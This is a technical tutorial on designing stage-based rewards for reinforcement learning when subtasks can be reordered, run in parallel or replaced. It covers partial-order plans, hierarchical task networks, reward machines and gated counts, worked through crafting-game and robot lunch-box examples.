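# Rewarding Completed Stages When Subtasks Can Be Reordered, Run in Parallel or Done in Different Ways

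## Stage counts, partial orders and task hierarchies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. For a long task, such as packing a lunch box with a robot arm or building a bridge in a computer game, designers often list the stages and give the agent a fixed reward for finishing each one. This suits tasks whose steps have a single fixed order. In many tasks, however, steps can be reordered, done in parallel, replaced by other steps or split into smaller ones, and a reward based on a list can then encourage the wrong behaviour. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding actions that achieve a goal, have described this flexibility since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary below comes from their work.

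### Reward, return and the case for paying by stage

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state, which describes the current situation, and chooses an action; the environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing, and gives each action a probability in each state. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones scaled down:

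G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A small γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), and a large one gives distant rewards more weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return, and the same reward thirty steps away adds about 0.04. An agent that earns one point at each of steps 10, 20 and 30 collects three points, but its return is only about 0.51. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

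The simplest reward for a task is given once, at the end, if the agent has succeeded. It matches the goal exactly, but an untrained agent may never receive it. Suppose an agent that acts at random has a one in ten chance of completing each stage. On average, it will finish a three-stage task once in a thousand attempts and a six-stage task once in a million. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, found this problem in a crafting game where the agent had to gather and combine materials. On tasks of four or five high-level steps, an agent that started with a random policy essentially never found the reward. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports a simulated task in which a single success took more than 12 million samples. With a reward only at the end, a robot that completes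 every step except the last also gets the same return as one that fails near the beginning, as Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out in *StructRL*.

Rewarding completed stages can help a good deal. Yin and colleagues trained a robot-control model on 16 simulated kitchen tasks, first with a reward only for complete success and then with an added reward of 0.3 for each subtask (complete success earned 2.0). The success rate rose from 41.3% to 47.4%. The gain varies with the learner. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), language models learned to build machine-learning systems. The larger of two models won a medal on 27.3% of tasks with milestone rewards, against 13.6% with a sparse reward given only for valid format and top performance. The smaller model won medals on 22.7% and 18.2%, respectively.

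Here, a subtask is a part of a task whose completion a program can detect, and a stage is a subtask that appears on a list. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) relies on a detector that returns 1 when a step completes a subgoal and 0 otherwise. In a simulated household, it returns 1 when the agent has picked up an object or finished heating it. Yin and colleagues rejected "approach the box" as a subtask because nobody could give a reliable yes-or-no test for it, and "open the gripper" because a robot also opens its gripper in failed attempts.

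### The bridge task

The crafting game of Andreas and colleagues, now known as CraftWorld, takes place on a two-dimensional grid modelled on Minecraft. The agent collects raw materials and turns them into objects at workshops. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the agent starts with nothing and must build either of two kinds of bridge.

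| Subtask | Needs | Gives | Uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| get wood | nothing | wood | nothing |
| get iron | nothing | iron | nothing |
| get grass | nothing | grass | nothing |
| use factory | wood and iron | bridge (iron) | wood and iron |
| use toolshed | wood and grass | bridge (rope) | wood and grass |

For the iron bridge, the agent must get wood before it uses the factory and must get iron before it uses the factory. Nothing settles whether wood or iron comes first. A set of such "this before that" constraints is a partial order, provided that it contains no cycles and that its constraints carry over (if *a* precedes *b* and *b* precedes *c*, then *a* precedes *c*). A partial-order plan consists of a collection of subtasks together with a partial order over them. The bridge task has two:

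- **Iron bridge:** get wood, get iron, use factory; wood before factory, iron before factory.
- **Rope bridge:** get wood, get grass, use toolshed; wood before toolshed, grass before toolshed.

A linearisation is one complete sequence of the subtasks that respects the partial order. Three subtasks can stand in six sequences, and for each kind of bridge two of the six are valid, which makes four linearisations in all:

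1. wood, iron, factory
2. iron, wood, factory
3. wood, grass, toolshed
4. grass, wood, toolshed

When constraints are few, the number of linearisations grows very fast with the number of subtasks. Four subtasks with no constraints between them have 24 linearisations, and ten have 3,628,800. A designer who writes down one sequence has picked one of these, often without noticing. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, attributed people's habit of thinking of plans as sequences to the fact that they usually carry them out one step at a time. Sacerdoti's planner stored a plan as a partial ordering of actions to avoid fixing the order too early.

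The completed set is the set of subtasks that the agent has finished. An agent building an iron bridge can pass through five completed sets: the empty set, {wood}, {iron}, {wood, iron} and {wood, iron, factory}. The number of finished subtasks takes only four values, because {wood} and {iron} both count as 1. But an agent with only wood is two subtasks away from either kind of bridge, while an agent with only iron is two away from the iron bridge and three from the rope bridge.

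The designer also cannot infer which subtasks are complete from what the agent is carrying. The factory consumes the wood and the iron, so the inventory goes from two items to one when the agent builds the bridge. A reward based on the inventory would drop just as the agent succeeded. To reward completed subtasks, the designer needs a record of what has happened.

### Three ways of counting stages

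A linear stage-count reward is linear in two separate senses. It gives the same fixed amount for each completed stage, so five stages are worth five times as much as one. The stages also form a line, with one correct next stage at every point.

*Grana* (2026), a system that estimates a robot's progress from camera images, combines both. The user supplies a list of K subtasks, and the system identifies the current one and estimates how much of it the robot has done. If the robot has finished k subtasks and a fraction p of the current one, overall progress is (k + p)/K. For example, a robot halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks has a progress of 6.5/9, or about 0.72. The list reflects the user's preferred order and level of detail, and a user may supply a different list for the same task, so the number measures progress through a chosen procedure. Training data can also impose a fixed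 order. For *SARM* (2025), another progress estimator for robots, the developers broke each task into a sequence of subtasks and discarded every demonstration that did not contain the complete sequence.

A designer can make either decision without the other. For example, a designer could award 1, 2 and 4 points for three stages in a fixed order, which keeps the order but gives up proportional rewards. The Farama Foundation's *Franka Kitchen*, a simulated kitchen for testing robot learning, keeps proportional rewards but has no fixed order. Its reward at each time step equals the number of listed tasks that the robot completed in that step. In the four-subtask version that *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) describes, the robot might have to deal with a microwave, a kettle, a light switch and a burner. It gets one point for each, so all 24 possible orders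 earn the maximum of 4.

Three kinds of count differ in how they treat order:

- A **chain count** follows a fixed list, and a stage counts only after all earlier ones on the list have counted.
- A **flat count** pays for each listed subtask once, whatever the order.
- A **gated count** pays for a subtask once, and only if its prerequisites are done.

Yin and colleagues use a gated scheme. Their example is a lunch box: the robot opens it, adds chicken and an apple in either order, and closes it. A robot that opens the box and shuts it again while it is empty has finished two of the four listed subtasks. A flat count pays it 2, and a gated count pays it 1, because closing the box has the two additions as prerequisites. (Their full method also pays less for a subtask that took longer, so it is a gated count in the strict sense only when the payments are equal.)

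The bridge task shows how all three differ. In a hypothetical reward scheme, each stage in the list "get wood, get iron, use factory" earns one point, and the finished bridge earns no bonus. The detector for the last stage fires whenever the agent operates the factory, with or without materials.

| What the agent does | Bridge? | Chain count | Flat count | Gated count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wood, iron, factory | yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
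| iron, wood, factory | yes | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| factory, wood, iron | no | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| wood, grass, toolshed | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the chain count, an agent that fetches iron first loses two of its three points for a working bridge and scores lower than an agent that built nothing. A designer could soften the rule by crediting an early stage once the agent has completed the missing stages before it. The second run then earns 3, but so does the third. The flat count also gives those two runs the same score. The gated count ranks the first three runs sensibly but gives a rope bridge only one point, since no list of iron-bridge stages includes grass or the toolshed.

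As long as a premature completion does not satisfy a later gate, the gated count reduces to a chain count if every stage requires all earlier stages, and to a flat count if no stage has prerequisites. Choosing any of the three counts therefore means choosing a partial order, even if the designer has not thought about order.

Any of these stage rewards can change which policy is optimal, because the agent now maximises them as well as success. Potential-based shaping adds reward without changing the optimal policies. The designer gives each state *s* a score Φ(*s*) and adds a reward of γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for a move from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount factor.

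### Hierarchies of tasks

A partial order only arranges a given set of subtasks. Planners use a hierarchical task network (HTN) to describe where that set came from and what other sets would have done the same job. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces hierarchical planning back to NOAH, a planner that appeared in 1975, the year of Sacerdoti's paper.

An HTN contains primitive tasks and compound tasks. The agent carries out a primitive task directly, and each primitive task has preconditions and effects like those in the table of bridge subtasks. A compound task must first be broken down using one of its methods. Each method replaces the task with a partially ordered set of smaller tasks, which may also be compound. Planning starts from an initial task and applies methods until only primitive tasks remain. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (Höller, Behnke and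 colleagues, 2019) defines a solution as any sequence of primitive tasks that the methods can produce and the agent can execute from the starting state. It compares the methods to the rules of a grammar and the primitive tasks to its words.

*A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with going to work. The task breaks down into leaving the house, travelling, and setting up at the office. Leaving the house breaks down further, with one method that uses the stairs and another that uses the elevator. Leaving the house comes before travelling whichever method applies. The HTN thus separates what a person wants done from how the person does it.

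The bridge task can be written as a very small HTN. "Make a bridge" is a compound task with two methods, one for each partial-order plan. A designer who wants more detail can also make "get wood" a compound task, with a single method that replaces it with "reach the wood" followed by "pick it up". Under Brand and colleagues' rule for such replacements, each new task has the same ordering relative to the outside tasks as the task it replaced. Both new steps must therefore come before the factory, but each can come before or after the iron. The iron-bridge plan now has four subtasks and three linearisations. In one of them, the agent goes to the wood, leaves to fetch iron, then returns to pick up the wood.

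The style of HTN determines whether that odd sequence is allowed. Aiello and Georgievski distinguish three styles. In totally ordered decomposition, the tasks form a single sequence, so the wood steps stay together. Unordered decomposition lets the steps of different tasks interleave but not run at the same time. Partially ordered decomposition also permits parallel execution wherever the constraints allow it.

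### Reward machines

The reward in a standard Markov decision process is Markovian, which means it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Rewarding stage counts also requires a record of earlier events, because the reward for using the factory may depend on what the agent did a hundred steps before. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) handles this dependence with a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads high-level events, tracks progress and issues the reward.

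The machine has a finite set of internal states, one of which is the starting state. A labelling function translates what happens in the environment into events such as "coffee" or "office". At every time step, the machine takes in the events that have just occurred, moves to a new state or stays in its current one, and issues a reward that depends on its state and those events. In one example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the agent has the coffee, then moves to its second. When the agent reaches the office, the machine issues a reward of 1 if it is in the second state and 0 if it is still in the first, so the reward for the same step depends on what the agent did earlier. If the agent breaks a decoration, the episode ends with no reward.

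The agent has to see the machine's internal state as well as the environment, since otherwise it could not tell whether to head for the coffee or the office. Together, the two form an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard learning methods apply. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian.

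Reward machines can implement all three counts, but the counts need different amounts of memory. For the iron-bridge list, a chain count needs four internal states, one for each position on the list. A gated count needs five, one for each set of completed stages that the partial order allows. A flat count needs eight, because any subset of the three stages may be complete. A reward machine cannot keep a tally without an upper limit, such as the number of times the agent has visited some place, but this doesn't matter here because a list of stages is finite.

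A reward machine enforces the order its designer chose. Varricchione and colleagues warn that learning may therefore converge to a policy that is optimal for the machine but poor for the task. If the machine requires *a* before *b*, the agent will do *a* first even when it starts closer to *b*. To avoid this, they generate the machine from all the partial-order plans for a goal.

### Four departures from a list

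**Reordering.** Two subtasks, such as getting wood and getting iron, may be possible in either order. A reward that requires one order then gives no credit for valid work done in the other, or leads the agent to take a longer route to earn the reward.

**Parallel work.** Suppose two agents share the bridge task, and one needs ten steps to fetch wood while the other needs ten to fetch iron. The count stays at 0 for nine steps, even when both agents have almost finished, then jumps to 2 at the tenth. Partial credit of the kind *Grana* gives does not fix this, because its formula includes only one unfinished subtask. When both materials are half fetched, it gives 0.5/3, whereas crediting both halves would give 1/3.

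**Alternatives.** A different set of subtasks may reach the same goal, as grass and the toolshed do. Andreas and colleagues gave their agents one fixed sequence of named steps per task. They acknowledged that in a maze they used, the prescribed route always led to the goal, but other, possibly shorter, routes might exist.

**Finer decomposition.** A designer can always split a stage into smaller ones, which can change the percentage of stages an agent has completed. An agent that has only fetched wood has completed one of the three iron-bridge stages, or 33%. If the designer splits "get wood" into reaching the wood and picking it up, the same agent has completed two of four stages, or 50%.

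## Finding which steps must come first and which can be swapped or replaced

Before paying for any stage, a designer has to find out which orderings the task requires. A list written as one sequence mixes real requirements with habit. Planning research provides a test for telling the two apart. For a task with a dozen or so subtasks, a designer can apply it by hand:

1. List the subtasks that a program can detect. For each one, note what it needs, what it gives and what it uses up or undoes.
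2. Take each pair of subtasks and ask what would go wrong if they swapped places. If nothing would, drop the ordering.
3. For each need, list every subtask that could supply it, including subtasks missing from the original list.

### Causal links and threats

A step may have to come first because it supplies something a later step needs. Planners call this connection a causal link. The bridge task has a causal link from getting wood to using the factory, because the factory needs wood.

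The other reason is to protect a causal link. A step threatens the link if it could undo what the supplier provides before the later step has used it, so the threat must come before the supplier or after the user. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (Islam, Noor and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives three possible reasons for an ordering: supplier before user, user before threat, and threat before supplier. A designer can drop any ordering that has none of them.

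The factory uses up the wood, but no other step in the iron-bridge plan needs wood, so the factory threatens nothing. To create a threat, suppose the agent must also weigh a piece of wood, which it has to be holding at the time. Weighing does not use the wood up. The task now has four subtasks and therefore six pairs:

| Pair | Ordering | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| get wood, use factory | wood first | causal link: the factory needs wood |
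| get iron, use factory | iron first | causal link: the factory needs iron |
| get wood, weigh wood | getting it first | causal link: weighing needs wood |
| weigh wood, use factory | weighing first | threat: the factory uses up the wood |
| get wood, get iron | none | |
| weigh wood, get iron | none | |

The factory step threatens the link between getting the wood and weighing it. It needs that wood, so it cannot come before "get wood" and must come after the weighing. Another option is to build the bridge first, then fetch more wood and weigh that. This plan has five steps, with the factory step before the second trip for wood.

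Whether a threat exists also depends on how the designer describes the world. Varricchione and colleagues' description of CraftWorld records whether the agent has wood, but not how much. If the agent can carry two pieces and the designer records the number, the agent can put one piece into the bridge and weigh the other afterwards. Weighing and using the factory then no longer have to happen in a fixed order.

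### Planning backwards from the bridge

Partial-order causal-link planning turns these rules into a search. The planner starts with two artificial steps: "start" supplies everything that is true at the outset, and "finish" needs everything the goal requires. A need is open if no causal link supplies it yet. For the original bridge task, the search in the algorithm of Varricchione and colleagues goes as follows:

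1. "Finish" needs a bridge, which either the factory or the toolshed can supply. The planner tries the factory, adds a causal link from it to "finish" and orders it first.
2. The factory needs wood and iron. The planner adds "get wood" and "get iron", each with a causal link to the factory and an ordering before it.
3. Neither new step needs anything, and no step threatens a link. The plan is complete. Nothing ever gave the planner a reason to order wood and iron, so they stay unordered.
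4. The planner goes back to its first choice and tries the toolshed, which leads to the rope-bridge plan.

If the agent must also weigh wood, "finish" has a second need. The planner adds "weigh wood", links it to the existing "get wood" step and finds that the factory threatens the link. It tries placing the factory in both permitted positions and rejects the one that would create a cycle. It also tries adding a new "get wood" step to supply the weighing, which produces the five-step plan.

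A partial-order planner typically returns a single plan. Varricchione and colleagues continue the search until it finds them all, because revisiting an earlier choice can reveal another way to reach the goal. In the worst case the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions, though a high-level description usually contains few. But the search can only use actions that the designer has described, so if the designer leaves out the toolshed, the planner cannot find the rope bridge.

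### One working sequence or all of them

Researchers use two definitions of a valid partially ordered plan. Höller, Behnke and colleagues, in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, follow the common HTN convention that a set of primitive tasks is executable if at least one of its linearisations works. They note that hybrid planning, which combines HTNs with causal links, requires every linearisation to work. Bäckström (1998), in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans*, also requires every linearisation to work.

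In the weighing task, a plan can be valid under the first definition but invalid under the second. Suppose a designer overlooks the threat and leaves out of the plan the requirement to weigh the wood before using the factory. The three remaining causal links allow five sequences. Three of them work, but in the other two the agent builds the bridge and then has no wood to weigh.

The weaker definition is enough for deciding whether a task can be done, since the planner can pick a sequence that works. With a reward, the learning agent picks the sequence, and it may pick any that the reward allows. An agent trained on the faulty order could collect the rewards for wood, iron and the bridge, then have nothing to weigh. A reward designer therefore needs every linearisation to work. An HTN borrowed from elsewhere may not meet this requirement, because its author may have guaranteed only that one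 linearisation works.

Instead of trying all the sequences, the designer can use an equivalent test that Muise, Beck and McIlraith (2016) set out in *Optimal Partial-Order Plan Relaxation via MaxSAT*, which requires that every need has a causal link and that no step threatens any link. A computer can run this test in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the plan's size.

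A plan can pass and still be a poor basis for a reward. A plan that fixes a single working sequence passes, because that sequence is its only linearisation, but it excludes any other sequences that work. The designer therefore also wants to remove constraints that the task does not need, so that the plan allows as many working sequences as possible.

### Relaxing a sequence into a partial order

Designers often already have one working sequence, perhaps from a demonstration. Many planning algorithms also start by finding a plan and then improve it, according to Bercher, Haslum and Muise's *A Survey on Plan Optimization*. Deordering removes ordering constraints from a plan while keeping it valid.

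Muise and colleagues describe a fast procedure for finding which steps must come first, which Kambhampati and Kedar published in 1994. For each condition a step needs, the procedure searches backwards through the sequence for the earliest step that supplies the condition without another step undoing it before it is needed. It keeps the ordering between the supplying step and the step that needs the condition, along with any orderings that prevent other steps from undoing the condition in between, and drops the rest.

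The demonstration "get wood, weigh wood, get iron, use factory" orders all six pairs of steps. The procedure keeps the four orderings in the table above and drops the two between getting iron and the wood steps, so the agent may fetch iron first, second or third. Planning researchers often measure the result by the share of pairs left unordered, called flex. Here it rises from 0 to 2/6, or about 0.33.

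Deordering cannot reverse an ordering, so the result depends on the demonstration. If the demonstrator built the bridge before going back for wood to weigh, the relaxed plan still puts the factory before the second trip, so it excludes the shorter plan in which the agent weighs the wood first. Reordering, however, allows any change to the constraints as long as the steps stay the same and the plan remains valid. Because the steps stay the same, the agent would still make two trips for wood.

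Bäckström illustrates the difference between deordering and reordering with a toy car. A factory has to mount a top and a set of wheels on a chassis, and before mounting the wheels it must pressurise an air container and inflate the tyres. The original plan mounts the wheels first and takes 29 time units, one step at a time. Deordering lets some steps overlap, which cuts the time to 25. The two mounting steps cannot overlap because the chassis can only be in one place, so deordering has to keep the wheels first. Reordering puts the top first, so the factory can mount it while preparing the tyres, which brings the total below 20.

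The reward should not require either order of mounting. To allow both, a partial order must leave the two steps unordered, with a separate rule that they may not overlap. A designer who only removes ordering constraints from a demonstration will miss this and require whichever order the demonstrator used.

### The cost of removing every unnecessary constraint

A deordering can be "least constrained" in two senses. It is minimal if removing any further constraint would make the plan invalid, and minimum if no other valid deordering has fewer constraints. Bäckström proved that an algorithm can find a minimal deordering in polynomial time whenever it can check validity in polynomial time. The algorithm keeps removing constraints until it can't remove any more without making the plan invalid.

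Finding the deordering or reordering with the fewest constraints is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a constant factor of the best one for either problem.

The difficulty comes from steps that supply the same thing. Suppose a plan visits a dairy for milk, a bakery for bread and a supermarket for both, then makes a breakfast that needs milk and bread. One valid order requires the dairy and bakery visits before breakfast and lets the supermarket visit happen at any time. This order is minimal because removing either constraint would make it invalid. Another valid order has only one constraint, that the supermarket visit comes before breakfast. When many suppliers overlap, choosing the fewest that cover every need is a well-known hard problem, and Bäckström's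 proof relies on it.

A reward designer should be wary of both answers, because the first order would deny credit to an agent that went straight from the supermarket to breakfast, and the second would deny it to one that used the dairy and the bakery. Breakfast requires milk and bread, from any source. After minimising the number of constraints, the designer still has to list the alternative suppliers.

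In practice, the computation is rarely an obstacle. Muise and colleagues relaxed the ordering of plans from 15 planning-competition domains, using a solver that guarantees the fewest ordering constraints. The fast procedure lacks this guarantee but matched the optimal deordering in all 323 plans they tested. The solver's encoding was mainly a problem for plans with more than 200 actions, far longer than any list of stages a person is likely to write. Reordering increased flex in 76 of 275 plans. In one airport problem, it raised the number of linearisations by more than 13 orders of magnitude.

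Those 15 domains were the flexible ones. Muise and colleagues left out 18 others in which, on average, less than 10% of pairs could be unordered. Many tasks have a nearly fixed order, so a list of stages suits them well.

### Steps that belong together

In some tasks, relaxing the order of individual steps cannot reveal all the valid orders. For example, a one-armed robot that must put chicken and a vegetable into a bowl has to pick up each item before placing it. Picking up the vegetable also threatens the link between picking up the chicken and placing it, because the robot must let go of the chicken to free its gripper. The robot can deal with either item first, but it should finish one before starting the other.

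No single partial order over the four steps expresses this. If the order contains only the two "pick up before placing" constraints, it allows six sequences, and in four of them the robot picks up the second item before it has placed the first. Adding constraints to rule out those four also fixes which item goes first. The designer can write two partial orders, one for each choice of first item, or treat each pick-up and its placement as a block. The blocks can go in either order, but their steps cannot interleave.

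Islam and colleagues compared methods that use blocks with methods that minimize the constraints between individual steps, on 3,345 plans from 46 domains. The block methods produced substantially higher flex. The researchers attribute this to causal links, because a minimum reordering works within the original plan's causal structure, while grouping steps changes that structure. One of the block methods also replaces parts of a plan with alternatives. These results give reward designers a reason to look for blocks and substitutes before trying to remove the last few constraints.

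In an HTN, an ordering may also have to stay because a method requires it. In *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy*, Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues (2026) keep every ordering that comes from a method and remove others that the actions do not need. This cut the number of constraints by about 10% on average across 71 benchmark problems. The reduction was nearly 28% in a satellite domain and zero in another. A method's ordering may reflect a real rule, such as a safety procedure that requires an inspection before a repair even though the repair would work without it, or the habit of whoever wrote the method. Causal links and threats do not show which, so the designer has to ask whoever set the task.

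### The limits of ordered groups

A common shortcut is to sort the subtasks into ordered groups. The agent may complete the subtasks within a group in any order, but must finish one group before starting the next. This format is easy to write and read. It can represent the iron bridge task exactly, as {get wood, get iron} followed by {use factory}, but it cannot express every partial order.

Suppose a robot is making dinner and has four subtasks:

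- *a*: boil water
- *b*: open the cupboard
- *c*: put pasta from the cupboard into the boiling water
- *d*: take a plate out of the cupboard

Boiling the water and opening the cupboard must both come before the pasta, and opening the cupboard must come before taking the plate. Five sequences satisfy these constraints:

| Sequence | Allowed by {*a*, *b*} then {*c*, *d*}? |
|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | yes |
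| *a*, *b*, *d*, *c* | yes |
| *b*, *a*, *c*, *d* | yes |
| *b*, *a*, *d*, *c* | yes |
| *b*, *d*, *a*, *c* | no |

In the last sequence, the robot opens the cupboard, takes out a plate, boils the water and adds the pasta. This order is sensible, but the grouping forbids it because the robot takes out the plate before boiling the water.

A different grouping would not help. The number of sequences a grouping allows is the product of the factorials of its group sizes. For four subtasks, this can be 1, 2, 4, 6 or 24, but not 5. Groupings that allow six or more sequences would let the robot add the pasta or take the plate too early, so a valid grouping allows at most four.

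The loss grows with longer tasks. Two independent chains of five steps each can be interleaved in 252 orders. A valid group can contain at most one step from each chain, so ordered groups allow at most 2⁵ = 32 of these orders.

Groups are enough unless some subtask has no required order relative to two others that must themselves be done in order. For example, the plate can be taken before or after either boiling the water or adding the pasta, but the water must be boiled before the pasta is added. In such cases, groups will either forbid a valid sequence or allow an invalid one. Listing each subtask's own prerequisites avoids this problem: none for *a* or *b*, {*a*, *b*} for *c*, and {*b*} for *d*.

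### Letting a language model write the groups

Yin and colleagues automate the analysis for their robot tasks by having a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, write ordered groups of subtasks. The model receives the task command and a set of instructions, but no demonstrations, example answers or list of the conditions the simulator can test. It must name each subtask with a short phrase of a fixed form, such as "grasp" followed by an object.

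The instructions include a verifiability filter, which excludes subtasks such as "approach the box", and a progress filter, which excludes ones such as "open the gripper". A rule-based program then matches each remaining subtask to a test on the simulator's state. It discards subtasks that have no suitable test, duplicate another or are already complete when the task begins. It also discards any it cannot time reliably from demonstrations, since the reward depends on speed.

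Neither filter checks for a reason why one group must precede another, and the resulting lists contain an ordering that fails the test in this section. For a task about searing meat, the default list puts the meat in the pan before the pan is on a lit burner, but a more detailed list puts the pan on the lit burner first, so the two orderings cannot both be necessary.

The more detailed lists also leave out some ordering constraints. For a task about storing leftovers, one list puts four steps in a single unordered group: grasping the chicken, placing it in the bowl, grasping the vegetable and placing it in the bowl. This probably does little harm, because a robot can hardly place food it has not picked up. A missing constraint is more dangerous when the environment lets the agent do the later step too early, such as closing a lunch box before filling it.

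Yin and colleagues convert the groups into a set of prerequisites for each subtask before calculating any reward. Their reward could therefore use the pasta order without modification, and only the format of the model's answer prevents this. Asking the model for prerequisites directly, with a reason for each, would remove the limit and give the designer reasons to check.

The quality of the lists affects what the robot learns. Yin and colleagues repeated the training with lists from a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and kept the training settings the same:

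| Length of task (time steps) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1,000 | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| 1,000–1,400 | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| 1,400–2,900 | 37.6% | 31.2% |
| All 16 tasks | 49.1% | 45.7% |

Overall success fell by 3.4 percentage points but stayed above the 41.5% achieved by the best competing training method. The longest tasks account for most of the fall. The small rise for medium-length tasks may be noise, because the main system's score on those tasks had a standard deviation of 1.7 points when Yin and colleagues evaluated it three times. Each model chose both the subtasks and their order, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much harm came from wrong ordering and how much from poorly chosen subtasks.

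## Crediting subtasks in any valid order

A designer who knows which orderings a task requires can build a reward that enforces only those. In the lunch-box task of Yin and colleagues, which is small enough to check by hand, the chicken and the apple can go in either order. Suppose the designer lists the stages as "open, chicken, apple, close" and gives one point for each, with no bonus for a finished lunch. Each detector fires at the moment the robot completes its subtask.

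| What the robot does | Lunch packed? | Chain count | Flat count | Gated count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open, chicken, apple, close | yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| open, apple, chicken, close | yes | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| open, close | no | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under the chain count, the robot that packs the apple before the chicken gets half the points for a complete lunch. It gets no point for the apple because the chicken is not in the box yet. It then gets a point for the chicken, but the next stage on the list is now the apple, which it has already added, so it gets no point for closing the box either.

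The loss grows with the number of foods. If a robot adds *n* foods in random order, the chain count credits the *j*th food on the list only if the first *j* went in exactly as listed, which has probability 1/*j*!. The average number of credited foods is

1 + 1/2! + 1/3! + … + 1/*n*!

and this sum stays below 1.72 however many foods there are. With five foods, the robot gets credit for closing the box in only one run out of 120.

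The flat count scores both packed lunches correctly, but it also rewards closing an empty box. An agent may seek that reward even if it can pack the lunch. Suppose that opening the box takes 10 steps, adding each food takes 10, and closing or reopening the box takes 2. With a discount factor of 0.95, packing the lunch directly gives a return of about 1.37. Closing the box right after opening it, then reopening it, adding both foods and leaving it open gives about 1.61, because the agent earns the point for closing 20 steps sooner. A bonus for a packed lunch would have to be worth about 6.7 stages before the direct route became the better choice. Under the gated count, the detour's return is about 1.07, so the direct route is better even without a bonus.

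The gated count also equals the highest chain count that a run can get under any valid list, provided that subtasks finish one at a time and the detectors fire only on completion. The gated count credits subtasks in a valid order, so some valid list begins with them in that order, and the chain count for that list credits them all. No valid list gives a higher count, because the chain count never credits a subtask before its prerequisites. The lunch box has only two valid lists, but even for a task with thousands, the gated count needs only one set of prerequisites per subtask.

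### Event, state and latched detectors

These scores depend on the type of detector used. An event detector fires only at the step when a condition becomes true. A state detector reports whether the condition is true at the current step. A latched detector switches on when the condition first becomes true and stays on for the rest of the run.

Suppose a robot shuts the empty box, reopens it, adds both foods and leaves the box open. It has done three of the four subtasks properly. The table compares its score with that of the robot that swapped the order of the foods, which should score 4.

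| Count and detector | Foods swapped | Shut empty, reopened, filled, left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, event | 2 | 3 |
| Chain, state | 4 | 3 |
| Chain, latched | 4 | 4 |
| Gated, event | 4 | 3 |
| Gated, state | 4 | 3 |
| Gated, latched | 4 | 4 |

Latching fixes the chain count when the foods are swapped, because the apple's detector is still on when the count reaches the apple. But once the foods are in, both counts credit the robot for closing the box even though it is open, because the "closed" detector has stayed on since the robot shut the empty box.

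State detectors give the right score in both cases, but they do not suit every subtask. A robot that has put the chicken in the box is no longer holding it, so a state detector for "grasp the chicken" may be off when the program needs it to be on. Yin and colleagues therefore latch their grasp detectors and use the current state for placing objects and opening or closing doors.

If the lunch box starts shut, a state detector for "closed" is on before the robot moves, so a flat count immediately gives credit the robot hasn't earned. A gate prevents this, because the robot has to open the box to add the food. Yin and colleagues' filter, which removes subtasks that are already complete at the start, would instead drop "close the box" from this task.

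Under all of these counts, the robot keeps a point after it undoes the work. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that credit. A language model reads each finished run and marks the steps at which the agent established, broke or repaired a condition. Each condition keeps its status until another event changes it. To regain the credit, the agent must both repair the condition and establish it again.

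The score is the average credit over all conditions. A broken condition gets 0. An established one normally gets 1, but if any of its prerequisites is broken, it gets e^(−λd), where *d* is the number of links to the nearest broken one. The reward for a step is the change in the score, which Chen and colleagues usually cap at 0.3 in either direction.

Suppose the chicken falls out as the robot shuts the lid. Opening the box and adding the apple keep full credit, the chicken gets 0, and closing the box gets e^(−λ). The score is 0.75 with λ = 0, which is the share of conditions that still hold. It is about 0.59 with λ = 1 and approaches 0.5 as λ grows and the credit for closing disappears. Chen and colleagues warn designers to define conditions so that normal progress doesn't cancel earlier work, so here shutting the lid must not count as undoing "open the box".

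Their formula does not replace a gate, however, because it reduces credit for subtasks that depend on a broken prerequisite, but not for subtasks that depend on one the agent never attempted. If the language model marks "close the box" as established when the box is empty, the robot gets the full quarter point. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, performance fell when they removed the reduction and when they replaced the dependency graph with a chain.

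### A gated reward, step by step

Yin and colleagues trained two vision-language-action models, GR00T-N1.5 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written command into robot movements. The models choose actions in chunks of 16 and 10, respectively. The reward works as follows:

1. Start each run with an empty completed set and a clock at zero.
2. After each chunk, find the subtasks that are not in the completed set but whose prerequisites all are.
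3. If the robot completed one of them during the chunk, pay 0.6 / (1 + T/T_d). Here T is the number of chunks since the last paid subtask, or since the start of the run. T_d is the average time that human demonstrators took to finish the subtask once its prerequisites were done.
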